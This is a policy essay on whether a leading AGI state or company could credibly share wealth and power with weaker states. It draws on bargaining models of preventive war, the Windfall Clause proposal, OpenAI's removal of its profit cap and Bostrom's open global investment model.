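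The Israeli voters also differ from a frightened follower in a more basic way, because they belonged to the stronger side and were choosing whether to support concessions to a weaker one. That makes them closer to citizens of the leader. Palestinian assets changed their votes about as much as Israeli ones, which suggests that a leader's citizens might become more willing to compromise if they invested in the follower, or even just in their own stock market. The experiment is much weaker evidence of how a government would act if it thought it might be conquered. No participant had to weigh a portfolio against the survival of the state, and voting for peace talks is a smaller step than leaving a dangerous rival alone.

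### Shareholders who went to war

Members of Parliament in seventeenth-century England are a closer parallel to a government, since they raised an army and fought their king. The first English joint-stock companies had let gentlemen with no trading experience buy shares in voyages and colonies. *Financial Asset Holdings and Political Attitudes* (Jha, 2015) compares 528 members of the Long Parliament, which Charles I summoned in 1640. Those with shares in overseas companies were 16 to 23 percentage points more likely to side with Parliament in the Civil War, depending on which other characteristics the paper controls for. They were also 21 to 25 points more likely to subscribe to a loan for the defence of London in 1642.

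Investors may simply have been bolder men who were also more willing to rebel. If so, members with shares in domestic companies would probably have been more rebellious too, but they did not clearly differ from other members. The study also uses chance variation in whether a member could legally sign a share contract when companies were offering new shares. This is stronger evidence than a plain comparison of investors with everyone else, but weaker than a randomised experiment.

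*Saumitra Jha* (Kinni, 2015) is an interview with Jha about why the shares mattered. The Crown had little freedom to tax at home but wide powers over foreign trade, and overseas customs grew from 5.2% of its revenue in 1552 to 52.5% on the eve of the war. It raised customs on the East India, Levant and Bermuda companies, which reduced their shareholders' earnings, and Charles himself held shares in a second East Indies venture. The investors first tried to win control over trade through legislation, then took part in a war that killed more than 200,000 people. Jha estimates that four of the five members of Parliament whom the king tried to arrest in 1642 would have been royalists if they had not owned shares.

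Jha also gives peaceful examples. After the American Revolution, investors from different states bought into the First Bank of the United States, which gave them a common interest in peace. In nineteenth-century Japan, the government gave the samurai bonds in exchange for their feudal rights, and some of those most likely to resist modernisation became bankers instead. Each deal took place within a single country, and the people who received the assets depended on the state that issued or protected those assets. A follower that depended on the leader in this way would already have lost much of the independence it was trying to keep.

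In England, the shares united the investors against the king, who controlled what their shares would earn. A foreign government with a large, non-voting stake in the leading AI company would be in a similar position. Each time the company or the host state made a decision that reduced the foreign government's returns, it would have more reason to demand control, especially as its stake became more valuable.

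## Why the promise to pay weakens as the leader grows

A follower that agrees to take a share of the leader's output gives up its best chance to resist, in return for payments that mostly fall due later, when the leader is much stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Nobody believes a promise that the promiser will later be able to break at a profit, so the two sides can fail to reach a deal that would leave both better off, even if neither is mistaken about the other.

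### How a good bargain fails

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) models two states that divide something of value every year, such as territory or income. Each year the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state either accepts it or fights. The winner of a war takes everything from then on.

In a made-up example of the problem, two states divide an income of 1 a year. Both value next year's income at 90% of this year's, so 1 a year forever is worth 10 today. The follower has a 70% chance of winning a war now, but only a 20% chance from next year on. A war costs each side 1.

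If the follower fights now, it can expect 6 (70% of 10, less the cost of 1), and the leader can expect 2. War would therefore waste 2 of the 10, and both would prefer a permanent split that gave the follower 65% of the income (worth 6.5) and the leader 35% (worth 3.5).

Next year, however, fighting will be worth only 1 to the follower, so it will accept a tenth of the income rather than fight, and the leader will demand the other nine-tenths. Even if the leader handed over all of the first year's income, the follower would get 1 now and a later stream worth 0.9, for a total of 1.9. The follower does better by attacking at once, which has an expected value of 6.

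In general, the follower attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the leader's chances of winning now and later, c is the follower's cost of war, and δ is the value of next year's income relative to this year's. In the example the left side is 0.42 and the right side is 0.01.

As Fearon stresses, the follower attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects the leader to attack. Each side in the model knows exactly what the other wants, so better spies or more sincere diplomats would not help. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have gained from promising to leave Austria's interests in the Balkans alone, but nobody could have held a stronger Russia to that promise. Fearon doubts that fear of Russia's growth caused the war by itself, but he thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk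 one.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out the most that a rising state can credibly offer. From next year, the leader in the example could get 7 by fighting, so it can't credibly promise to accept less than 7 of the 10. That leaves at most 3 for the follower, worth 2.7 today. Adding all of the first year's income raises the best credible offer to 3.7, still well below the 6 that the follower expects from war.

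Powell shows that war follows if power shifts by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. If both are patient and war destroys a fraction d of what they are dividing, the rising state's chance of winning must jump by more than d/(1 − d). If war destroys a fifth, an attack is worthwhile when the jump is more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half, no jump is large enough. So a follower has little reason to start a nuclear war, which would destroy more than half of almost anything. A cyberattack on a data centre destroys far less, so a much smaller shift could justify it. But it would probably only delay the leader, whereas a war in the model decides the outcome permanently.

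The growth gap opens gradually. But *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin, 2017) extends the analysis to many periods and finds that slow, persistent shifts in power can also cause war, sometimes only after a delay.

The historical record is less alarming than the models. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) finds that power shifts have only sometimes led to war. Authoritarian leading states in decline tended to prefer preventive war, but no democracy had ever started one. The paper predates the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which many people regard as preventive. Its finding adds to the reasons Rendall and colleagues give for doubting that there would be a war over AI, though a follower with an authoritarian government would be more worrying.

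Governments have the same trouble making promises to their own citizens. According to the Coase theorem, people who can bargain freely and enforce their contracts will choose whatever makes their total gain largest, then divide it. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), the economist Daron Acemoglu explains that this fails in politics because no outside agency can force those in power to keep their word. For example, a merchant who lends to a king would have to sue him before a judge the king appoints. *The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment, supports this explanation. Participants reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if using them meant redistributing political power. A leader that wants followers to believe its promise to pay may have to give up some control as well as money.

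### When it pays to stop paying

We can calculate when the leader would default on the 20% deal between the economies growing at 30% and 3%. Suppose that if the leader stops paying, the follower can use sanctions, sabotage or withheld supplies to inflict a yearly loss equal to half the follower's annual output. The leader compares this loss with the payment it would save.

| Year | Payment saved | Loss the follower can inflict | Loss if it also uses half the year's transfer |
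|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| 4 | 57 | 56 | 85 |
| 7 | 125 | 61 | 124 |
| 10 | 276 | 67 | 205 |
| 20 | 3,801 | 90 | 1,991 |

The payment grows by 30% a year, while the loss from breaking the promise grows by only 3%. The leader gains by breaking the promise when (1.30/1.03)^t exceeds 2.5, after about 3.9 years. If the follower can also turn half of each year's transfer into damage, the threshold rises to 5, which is reached after about 6.9 years.

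The later date is generous to the follower, because a leader that defaults withholds that year's transfer. If the follower can use only half of the previous year's transfer, the promise holds until about year 6.0. The promise holds longer if the follower buys weapons that last. If it spends half of every transfer on weapons that lose 30% of their effect each year, the promise holds until year 12.

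Adding allies of the same kind delays the leader's default surprisingly little. If ten followers could each do as much damage as this one and shared the same 20% transfer, the leader would still gain from defaulting after 13.8 years. Each tenfold increase in the damage they could do together delays the default by only about ten years.

The result is quite different if the follower can always destroy a fixed fraction k of the leader's output, however large that output becomes. The leader then loses kY_L by defaulting and saves sY_L. Both amounts grow at the same rate, so the promise holds in every year as long as

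k > s

In the first version of the example, k starts at 50%, falls below 20% just before year 4, and reaches 5% by year 10 and 0.5% by year 20. Enforcement therefore has to grow with the leader. In year 20, the follower would need to threaten a loss of more than 3,801 units, about 21 times its own output. Nuclear weapons can do damage on that scale relative to their cost, and technical controls over the leader's chips might too, if the leader finds no way around them.

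Keeping up such a threat can become a reason for war. Powell describes a state that can deter its rival but finds that doing so forever would cost more than fighting once. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A follower whose deterrent had to grow by 30% a year might quickly reach the point where continued deterrence would cost more than war.

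The dates above come from a simple calculation that compares one year's payment with one year's loss, ignores the leader's reputation and does not discount the future. Looking further ahead would not make the leader keep its promise, because once the payment exceeds the loss, it does so in every later year. The calculation also assumes that the follower would certainly retaliate. Retaliating would also hurt the follower, so a leader that doubted the follower would do it might default sooner. On the other hand, a single strike that crippled the leader's growth for years would cause much more than one year's loss.

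The follower can do the same calculation, and this may break the deal before year 4. The leader has promised 16,404 units over years 0 to 20, but by the end of year 3 it will have paid 124, less than 1%. A follower that expects a default in year 4 will consider whether it could get more by acting in year 3, while it is still relatively strong. If the leader expects the follower to act in year 3, it has no reason to make that year's payment, which was meant to keep the peace. The default then moves to year 3, and the same reasoning moves it to year 2 and eventually to the start. This is less likely if neither side knows when the default would come, or if fighting would be so damaging that the follower would rather accept whatever the leader pays.

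### Default by small steps

The leader can stop paying gradually. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models two states dividing territory that also determines how strong they will be next year. If strength changes smoothly with territory, they never fight. One state repeatedly takes an amount of territory just small enough that the other would rather give it up than go to war.

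In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and each slice has size c(1 − δ)². With the war cost and discounting of the earlier example, that is 1% of the territory a year, so a state that starts with half loses everything in fifty years without a war. A leader could cut the 20% transfer in the same way, with each cut too small to be worth a war. The transfer might fall to 19% one year and 18% the next, perhaps through a new tax or a change in accounting rules.

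How much the weaker side ends up conceding depends on how much resources affect military strength. If a small gain in resources greatly improves a state's odds of winning a war, the weaker side loses nearly everything. If a small gain makes little difference, the concessions stop at a rough balance of power. A nuclear-armed follower should be closer to the second case while its deterrent works. Sudden jumps in military power are more dangerous. In Fearon's model, a mountain pass that gives its owner a sharp military advantage can cause a war, because the side that gives it up cannot trust the other not to demand more. Powell finds that if war destroys a fixed fraction of what is at stake, the jump has to be fairly large to cause one. An AI system that suddenly revealed where a follower's submarines were might produce a large enough jump.

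The leader could also share the sources of its strength, so that less power shifts. Fearon points out that a rising state may want to do this to avoid being attacked. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was supposed to let its rivals gain some too, as an example of this. In AI, compensation would mean handing over chips or models. Dividends have the same effect only if the follower can turn them into comparable capability.

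### Payments that need no enforcement

Some payments can keep the peace even when no one can enforce a promise. In the model in *Peace agreements without commitment* (Beviá and Corchón, 2009), one side can pay the other before either decides whether to attack. The payment leaves the payer with less to steal and gives the recipient more to lose, so once paid, the recipient prefers peace even though it has made no binding promise.

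In the basic model, the poorer side is the likely attacker because it has little to lose. If the resources both sides spend on war are permanently lost, the poorer side attacks when it holds less than a quarter of the combined total. The richer side can prevent this by giving the poorer side enough to reach a quarter. In year 10 of the growth example, that would take 244 units, or about 18% of the leader's output, so a 20% share would be enough. If every combination of inequality and war cost in the model is equally likely, payments reduce the chance of war from 39% to under 5%. Those figures are averages over assumptions, not forecasts, but they show that some deals can hold without an enforcer.

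Peace payments fail when inequality is extreme. By year 20 the follower produces only about 1% of the combined output. Buying peace would leave the leader with 75% of the total, while fighting such a weak opponent would leave it with an expected 82%, so the leader would rather fight than pay. In the worst case, payments work only if the poorer side has at least 2.9% of the total, and the follower falls below that around year 15. Payments also fail if war causes very small losses, or if one side can win by a surprise attack without any losses of its own.

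If the richer side is also better at fighting, it may become the likely attacker, and the poorer side then has to pay for peace. Beviá and Corchón mention the tribute that Christian kingdoms extorted from Moorish ones in eleventh-century Spain. Two centuries earlier, Christians had paid similar tribute to the Moors.

A version with two periods leads to the same conclusions, but each side's income is the same in both periods, so neither side grows faster than the other. In a real arrangement, the leader would decide again each year whether peace was worth paying for, and it might stop paying once the follower could no longer do it much harm.

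### Reputation, law and shareholders at home

A leader that breaks its promise to one partner gives the others reason to distrust it. It may need their trade, their investors' money or their signatures on other treaties, so it could easily lose more than it saved by not paying. This is a serious deterrent while the leader depends on other countries, but that dependence is likely to shrink. In year 20, ten followers would together produce 1,806 units, less than half the yearly payment of 3,801. Even a complete boycott might cost the leader less than paying, unless the followers supplied something it could not make itself, such as chip-manufacturing equipment.

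For reputation to deter cheating, the victim must also survive. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. People who expect to meet again can normally punish a cheat next time, but a dead gunslinger cannot, and neither can a state that the leader has permanently disarmed. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that no realistic commitment between states will change their calculations if they think their survival is at stake. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* observes that treaty-breakers usually risk isolation and worse trade, but that other countries could not meaningfully constrain a state with a decisive strategic advantage. The essay judges that a country which alone developed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would more likely than not gain such an advantage.

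Domestic law is more promising because breaking it could damage the leader's own economy, and that damage would grow as the economy did. Suppose that confiscating foreigners' dividends would frighten the leader's own investors enough to cut its output by 5%. Then k would stay at 5% however rich the leader became. That could protect a transfer of 4%, but not one of 20%. A 4% transfer would cap the ratio of resources at 24 to 1. But the government might avoid the damage by passing a law that affected only foreigners and reassuring everyone else. Even a sincere government cannot promise that the law will stay the same because, as Powell notes, one Congress cannot bind another.

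Members of the leader's elite, such as ministers and generals, might oppose a default if they own the same shares as the foreigners, because they would lose their own dividends too. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2006) argues that the decision to fight depends on what the people making it stand to gain and lose, which may differ from what their country stands to gain and lose. If the two match and treaties are enforceable, some payment can always prevent a war, but if they differ, there may be no such payment.

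But the same shareholders could profit from a default aimed only at foreigners. If insiders own 10% of a company and the state cancels the foreigners' 20%, the insiders' stake rises to 12.5%. They would have reason to object only if they feared losing their own shares next, or if the state could not easily tell foreign shares from domestic ones. Powell also shows that a faction may choose war because victory would help it stay in power, even though its country would do better to settle. Stopping payments to foreigners might be just as useful to a government that was about to lose an election.

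### Would a rich leader pay anyway?

A rich enough leader might pay simply because it would cost so little. Doubling the follower's income would take 9.7% of the leader's output in year 10, 0.95% in year 20 and 0.09% in year 30. A government that cared about foreigners even a thousandth as much as about its own citizens might be willing to pay that, and one that didn't care about them at all might still pay because it preferred its neighbours to be contented rather than desperate.

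This is a good reason to expect help with living standards, but a much weaker reason to expect a lasting share of power. A 20% transfer costs the leader 20% of its output however rich it is. Doubling the follower's income in year 20 is cheap, but the leader still has 52 times the follower's resources afterward, and the ratio keeps rising.

A leader rich enough to pay easily could also stop paying with little harm to itself. It could demand votes at the United Nations or land for military bases in exchange for the next payment, and a follower that had come to depend on the money would find it hard to refuse. The payments would also have to survive every change of government. If there is a 2% chance each year that a new government will end them for good, there is a 33% chance that they will have ended within 20 years and a 64% chance within 50. Forethought has a similar worry about the first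 AGI project, which might give power back to others, for example by publishing its models, but would decide for itself whether to do so.

Still, a promise that the leader will probably keep may be enough to prevent a war. In the earlier example of two states dividing an income of 1 a year, a promise of 65% is worth 6.5 to the follower if the leader keeps it, and 1.55 if the leader pays for one year and then takes nine-tenths of the income. Fighting now is worth 6, so the follower should accept the promise only if it thinks the leader is at least 90% likely to keep it. But if war would cost the follower 4 instead of 1, fighting is worth only 3, and a 40% chance is enough.

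*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reaches a similar view of how the United States might convince rivals that it would not abuse a decisive advantage over them. If rivals are very confident that the United States will gain such an advantage and want to abuse it, reassuring them would take great effort and technical breakthroughs. If they are unsure, which the paper considers more realistic, reassurance might keep them from becoming afraid enough to start a war.

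*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests that better lie detection could show whether leaders mean to honour the treaties they sign. That would help a follower judge the people now in office, but it could not show what their successors would do, or what the same people would do once defaulting became much more profitable. A follower that relied on the leader's good intentions would have to worry about every election or coup there, long after losing the ability to resist. It would have much less reason to worry about who was in charge if it could still destroy more than a fifth of the leader's output.

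## Pledges by AI companies to give away extreme profits

A company that is far from earning enormous profits gives up little by promising to donate part of them, so it might agree to bind itself years before it becomes powerful. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, drafted a contract in which an AI company makes a binding pledge to donate a large part of its profits if they ever reach a level that no company has reached before. They see an advantage in not needing governments to act, because they doubt that states would agree to tax such profits and share the proceeds with the whole world.

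### The terms

The company signs the contract with a distributor, an organisation that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. The amount the company owes depends on its yearly pre-tax profits as a percentage of gross world product, the total output of all countries. O'Keefe and colleagues give an example scale that works like income tax brackets.

| Part of the profits, as a percentage of gross world product | Fraction the company owes |
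|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

They found no company in history with profits above 1% of world product. Apple's profits were about 0.06% in 2018, and only the oil company Saudi Aramco had reached the second bracket.

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion and 1% of the next $2,412 billion, which is $24 billion. It owes 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion, or $464 billion. The total is $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits.

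Such payments would narrow the gap between leader and follower only a little. Suppose the leader's economy makes up nearly all of world output, and AI profits equal 15% of it. If one company earned all those profits, it would owe 4.3% of the leader's output. Even if all of that money went to the follower, the leader could still have up to 22 times as many resources. If five companies split the profits equally, each would be in a lower bracket, so together they would owe only about 2%, and the leader could have up to 48 times as many resources as the follower.

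The follower might not get the money. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether to divide it equally among countries or among people, or to give it to the poorest first. They want the distributor to spend effectively, be accountable and give the world's people some voice, but they also suggest letting the companies influence the spending, to win their support. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* objects that the main beneficiaries would be the companies' managers, who would have more effective wealth and power than under ordinary corporate governance. A follower worried about domination would want its own entitlement written into the contract, because a fund that spent everything on malaria, for example, would do a great deal of good without changing the balance of power.

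### Why a company might sign early

Suppose that in 2019 a company had a 1% chance of earning that $5 trillion in 2060 and every year afterwards. Discounted at 10% a year, the payments would have been worth $65 billion in 2019 if they were certain. The 1% chance reduces that to $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

The low expected cost also matters legally, because directors must act in the company's interest. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts accept reasonable charitable gifts. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the pledge by its expected cost on the day of signing, as it would judge a grant of share options. For example, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005 that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, although the company had been valued at $100 million earlier that year.

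In return, the company might find it easier to recruit, and governments might be less inclined to seize its assets. The making of the atomic bomb provides a loose precedent. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, earned so much from uranium that it feared nationalisation, and in 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

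But the pledge is cheap only for a company that will probably never have to pay. If a company had an even chance of earning $5 trillion a year starting in five years, the same calculation would put the expected cost at about $1.4 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that companies will become less willing to sign as their prospects improve, and they already considered the project urgent in 2020.

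### What the pledge does to a race

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the pledge to the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, in which lower enmity (e) between competitors makes them more careful. The winner now gives away a fraction g of its prize, and d measures how little the companies value the causes that receive the money. If d is 0.4, a donated dollar is worth 60 cents to them.

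The winner and the losers value the donation equally, so the more the winner gives away, the less there is to gain by winning. Enmity falls from e to

e × (1 − g)/(1 − gd)

If the winner gives away everything, enmity falls to zero and nobody gains by cutting corners.

In the paper's main example, two companies know each other's capabilities, enmity is 0.5, and the maximum capability, μ, is 2. Without a pledge, the formulas give a 23% risk of disaster. If d is 0.4, giving away a fifth of the prize reduces the risk to 20%, giving away half reduces it to 15%, and giving away all of it removes the risk. A modest pledge therefore does little for safety, and the scale above would take only 18% of the profits of a company that earned a tenth of world product.

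Two companies that do not yet know which of them will be ahead would both gain from pledging to give everything away, provided d is no more than about 0.4. They would give up the prize but avoid the disaster. They are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. With five companies, the limit on d rises to about 0.67, so they would sign even if they liked the donations less than a rival's victory.

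The pledge fails if the companies consider the donations almost as bad as a disaster, as a government might consider financing an enemy. It also fails if any competitor refuses to join, because in the model it takes effect only once all of them have signed. The model also assumes that the winner pays what it pledged.

Bova and colleagues conclude that companies which sign early will rarely want to leave once they learn each other's strength, although the leader may want to renegotiate. But their own formulas imply that the company that turns out to be ahead will usually regret signing. In the main example, a winner that has pledged everything gets a result worth 0.6 if d is 0.4. Without the pledge, the stronger company's expected result equals its level of safety, and a company with a comfortable lead can be careful anyway. The stronger company would do better without the pledge whenever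 its safety level is above 0.6, which happens in about 72% of cases. Both companies sign because neither knows who will be ahead.

### Ways out of the contract

A company that regrets its pledge might try to avoid it by booking the profits in a subsidiary or a parent company. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent this by binding the parent and counting the profits of the whole group, wherever it earns them. The company also could not pay the profits out as dividends before the distributor claimed its part, because the law allows dividends only from what is left after a company's debts, and the pledge would be a debt. If the company sold its AI to a buyer that had not signed, the price would count as profit, so shareholders would gain nothing from a sale at full value.

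A dishonest sale is harder to stop. Suppose the managers know that one division is about to produce an enormously profitable AI system, but outsiders don't. They could transfer the division to another company in exchange for that company's shares, then give those shares to their own shareholders. The distributor would have to prove what the division was really worth at the time, and perhaps also that the buyer knew about the scheme.

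*England & Wales & Windfalls*, a law student's analysis of how the pledge would fare under English law, also concludes that dividends are not a problem but raises serious concerns about remedies. English courts usually order whoever breaks a contract to pay damages. If the company breaks the pledge before the windfall arrives, the judge has to estimate the chance that it would have earned trillions, and may award nothing if that chance seems remote. A court can sometimes order a company to keep its promise, but generally not if damages would be adequate, if the promise was a pure gift, or if the order would make the company break a contract with an innocent buyer.

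If the company owes $488 billion and has a 30% chance of winning in court, it can expect to pay about $342 billion plus legal costs, so it may do better by breaking its promise. Drafters could reduce this problem by having the distributor provide something in return for the pledge and by naming experts in advance to assess any damages. A duty to act in good faith would also help, but English courts tend to interpret such duties narrowly.

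Competition law is another possible obstacle. The British authorities can treat companies' public signals about their future conduct as collusion, which would make the pledges void and could bring fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. According to the English analysis, this is unlikely if companies do not urge one another to sign. But in Bova and colleagues' model, the pledge works only if all competitors join together, which is the kind of coordination a regulator might question.

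Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that a company trying to escape such a pledge would hopelessly outmatch the people who drafted it. A company earning $11 trillion a year might rationally spend $10 trillion on escaping the pledge, while the drafters might have had $10 million to close its loopholes, a ratio of a million to one. He doubted that any court case had ever been fought at much more than a thousand to one. When McDonald's sued two campaigners for libel in 1990, the company reportedly spent several million dollars and the campaigners about £30,000.

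Leike's figure is too high for the scale above. If world product were $268 trillion, the company would owe about $1.7 trillion and would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid paying. But the ratio would still be 170,000 to one. A better answer is that the thousandth lawyer adds much less than the first. O'Keefe has also replied that the contract should make the company pay the other side's legal costs and should name one recipient or a few, each with enough at stake to sue. A follower's government would be a strong recipient because it has its own lawyers and treasury, although it would probably have to sue in the host state's courts.

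The company could also pay in shares, or in bonds that turn into shares once profits pass the threshold. English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique, such as a special class of shares, than to order it to pay money. O'Keefe considers a tradable security the best form for the pledge. However, the company might have to exempt new shares from the pledge to keep attracting investors, and it could then shrink the distributor's portion by selling more of them.

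None of these repairs helps if the company no longer has to obey a court. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a company with a windfall would be one of the most powerful agents in the world and might bribe or threaten judges. One of their suggestions is to give the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in litigation. But the distributor would depend on the company to hand over the AI, which is the same commitment problem.

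### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and created a company in 2019 to raise money from investors. It promised to cap first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. It expected to set lower multiples for later investors. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. O'Keefe and colleagues, whose funders included OpenAI, cited the cap as a precedent for their clause.

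OpenAI seems to have loosened its profit cap well before removing it. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would become 619 times after ten years and more than 3,800 times after twenty. An investment still below its cap in 2025 would never reach it if it grew by 20% a year.

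In May 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI planned to remove the cap. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said demand for AI tools had been much greater than expected, and easier access to capital would help the company make acquisitions. OpenAI removed the cap in October as part of a recapitalisation, which changed its ownership structure. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*, OpenAI was by then worth $500 billion, and the investor SoftBank could have cut its investment from $30 billion to $20 billion if the restructuring had failed.

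The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares instead. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, values them at about $130 billion, roughly 26% of the company. The Foundation will receive more shares if the company's valuation reaches a milestone. It plans to spend an initial $25 billion on health and on protection against AI's risks.

Whether this was a good exchange depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps totaled $1 trillion and the nonprofit was entitled only to the excess.

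| Total the company eventually pays out | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

These figures are invented and leave out the extra shares, but they show that the trade leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI does fairly well, and much worse off if OpenAI earns the kind of profits that O'Keefe and colleagues designed their clause for.

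The main outside check came from the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, in this case "all of humanity". OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After the two attorneys general intervened, it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

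Kathy Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, reviewed the plan for a year with a financial adviser and obtained eight commitments before she agreed not to object. None of them limits what investors can earn, but they let the nonprofit appoint and remove the company's directors, let its safety committee stop the release of a model, and require the directors to disregard shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security.

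OpenAI got rid of the cap by renegotiating, without having to win in court, once the sums had become large and investors were offering more money for different terms. An independent distributor would make a windfall clause harder to change, because the company would need its consent. But a distributor might sensibly accept $130 billion in shares now in place of a small chance of trillions later. That bargain could be good for a charity but bad for a follower, which needs the payments most if the leader becomes enormously rich. OpenAI is only one case, and its nonprofit got something valuable in return, so it is better evidence that companies will renegotiate such pledges than that they will refuse to pay.

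### Who decides what the AI does

No leading AI company appears to have adopted a windfall clause by late 2026. Anthropic has discussed similar aims, but mainly as policies for governments. In June 2026, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic AI Disruptions* (2026), the company listed basic income, sovereign wealth models and equity sharing as possible responses to unprecedented unemployment. Fortune (2026) reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested funding a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax. Anthropic committed $200 million to research on such policies. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that national taxes mostly benefit the collecting country's citizens, so an American tax would probably do little for a foreign follower.

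A pledge kept in full would reach further than a national tax, but the company would still control its AI. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the clause shares profits but not control, and any shares they would give the distributor would be non-voting. In OpenAI's case, the attorneys general bargained over control but secured it for the nonprofit's own board. The cap had promised the rest of humanity money but no access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft, an investor, kept its rights to those methods until 2030 or until AGI was verified, whichever came first.

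A private contract would not bind the host state, which could still tax the windfall or order the company to work for its armed forces.

A follower could also be in danger long before any payment was due, because the clause depends on profits and not on what the AI can do. A company that spent all its revenue on research might develop a system that could disable the follower's defences while its profits were still close to zero and it owed the follower nothing.

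## Company shares open to investors worldwide

In Bostrom's open global investment model, the companies building AGI sell shares worldwide. A government that buys shares has an asset it can hold or sell long before the company earns a windfall, and the shares may also carry votes. The model relies on both the asset and the votes. Bostrom describes the present situation as a rough approximation of the model. He isn't very confident in the idea, and offers it mainly for comparison with a national or international AGI project.

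### One company or several

Bostrom doesn't take a position on how many companies there should be. An arrangement with several would look much like today's industry. If there were only one, the host government would help its chosen company pull far ahead, perhaps by subsidising it, letting it buy up its competitors, or restricting everyone else's access to advanced chips. A company with no close competitor could stop to test its safeguards without being overtaken. If there were several companies and one refused to sell a dangerous product, another might sell it instead.

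A follower has reasons to prefer several companies to one. Competition passes more of the gains to customers, and an investor can buy shares in every plausible winner. The single-company version is much more demanding for a rival state. Bostrom suggests that the United States might press other countries to ban competing projects, so a rival might have to give up its own AI programme and accept shares in the American one.

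### Buying profits without buying votes

A rival country might be limited to ordinary shares, even within the 20% cap on any one country. Bostrom suggests that the company could reserve the share classes with 10 or 1,000 votes per share for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The 1,000-vote class might go to founders and other key parties. He adds that the United States could offer the right to buy such shares in negotiations, for example to persuade countries to join its restrictions on chip exports.

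The table shows an invented company with 1,000 shares, in which a rival state has bought as much as the cap allows.

| Owner | Shares held | Part of the profits | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | 200 with 1 vote each | 20% | 1.7% |
| Other public investors | 700 with 1 vote each | 70% | 5.9% |
| Investors from partner countries | 90 with 10 votes each | 9% | 7.6% |
| Founders | 10 with 1,000 votes each | 1% | 84.7% |

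The rival would receive a fifth of the profits and have almost no say.

A foreign government would have some influence besides its votes. It could regulate the company's products within its own borders, put diplomatic pressure on the host state, or seize any data centres on its territory. If the company were a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a legal duty to pursue a public mission as well as profit, the government could also sue it for neglecting that mission. In Delaware, owning $2 million of stock in a listed company is enough to bring such a suit. But judges there generally accept a decision by directors who were informed and had no personal interest in the outcome, so the government would probably lose unless the directors had behaved outrageously.

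### Why rely on property law

Investors could start using the model almost at once, because stock exchanges, company law and courts already exist. A guide to the proposal on the forum LessWrong estimates that setting it up would take months, compared with years for an international project. Bostrom thinks property rights would bind the American government more firmly than a treaty. If Congress passes a law that contradicts an earlier treaty, American courts apply the newer law. The Constitution's Fifth Amendment, however, requires due process and "just compensation" when the government takes property. Foreign shareholders, including states, can sue to enforce this.

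He also expects powerful shareholders to defend these rights. Multinational companies seek similar protection when they bring in prominent local families as co-investors to build in a country with unreliable courts.

These protections cover the value of an investment more than any influence that came with it. The Fifth Amendment allows the government to nationalise a company as long as it pays compensation. A follower with a fifth of the shares would then be paid for them but lose its votes. Bostrom mentions the Sioux, whose land in the Black Hills the United States seized in 1877. The Supreme Court confirmed an award of about $100 million in 1980, but the Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. A follower that had bought shares to gain some say over AGI might also consider money a poor substitute.

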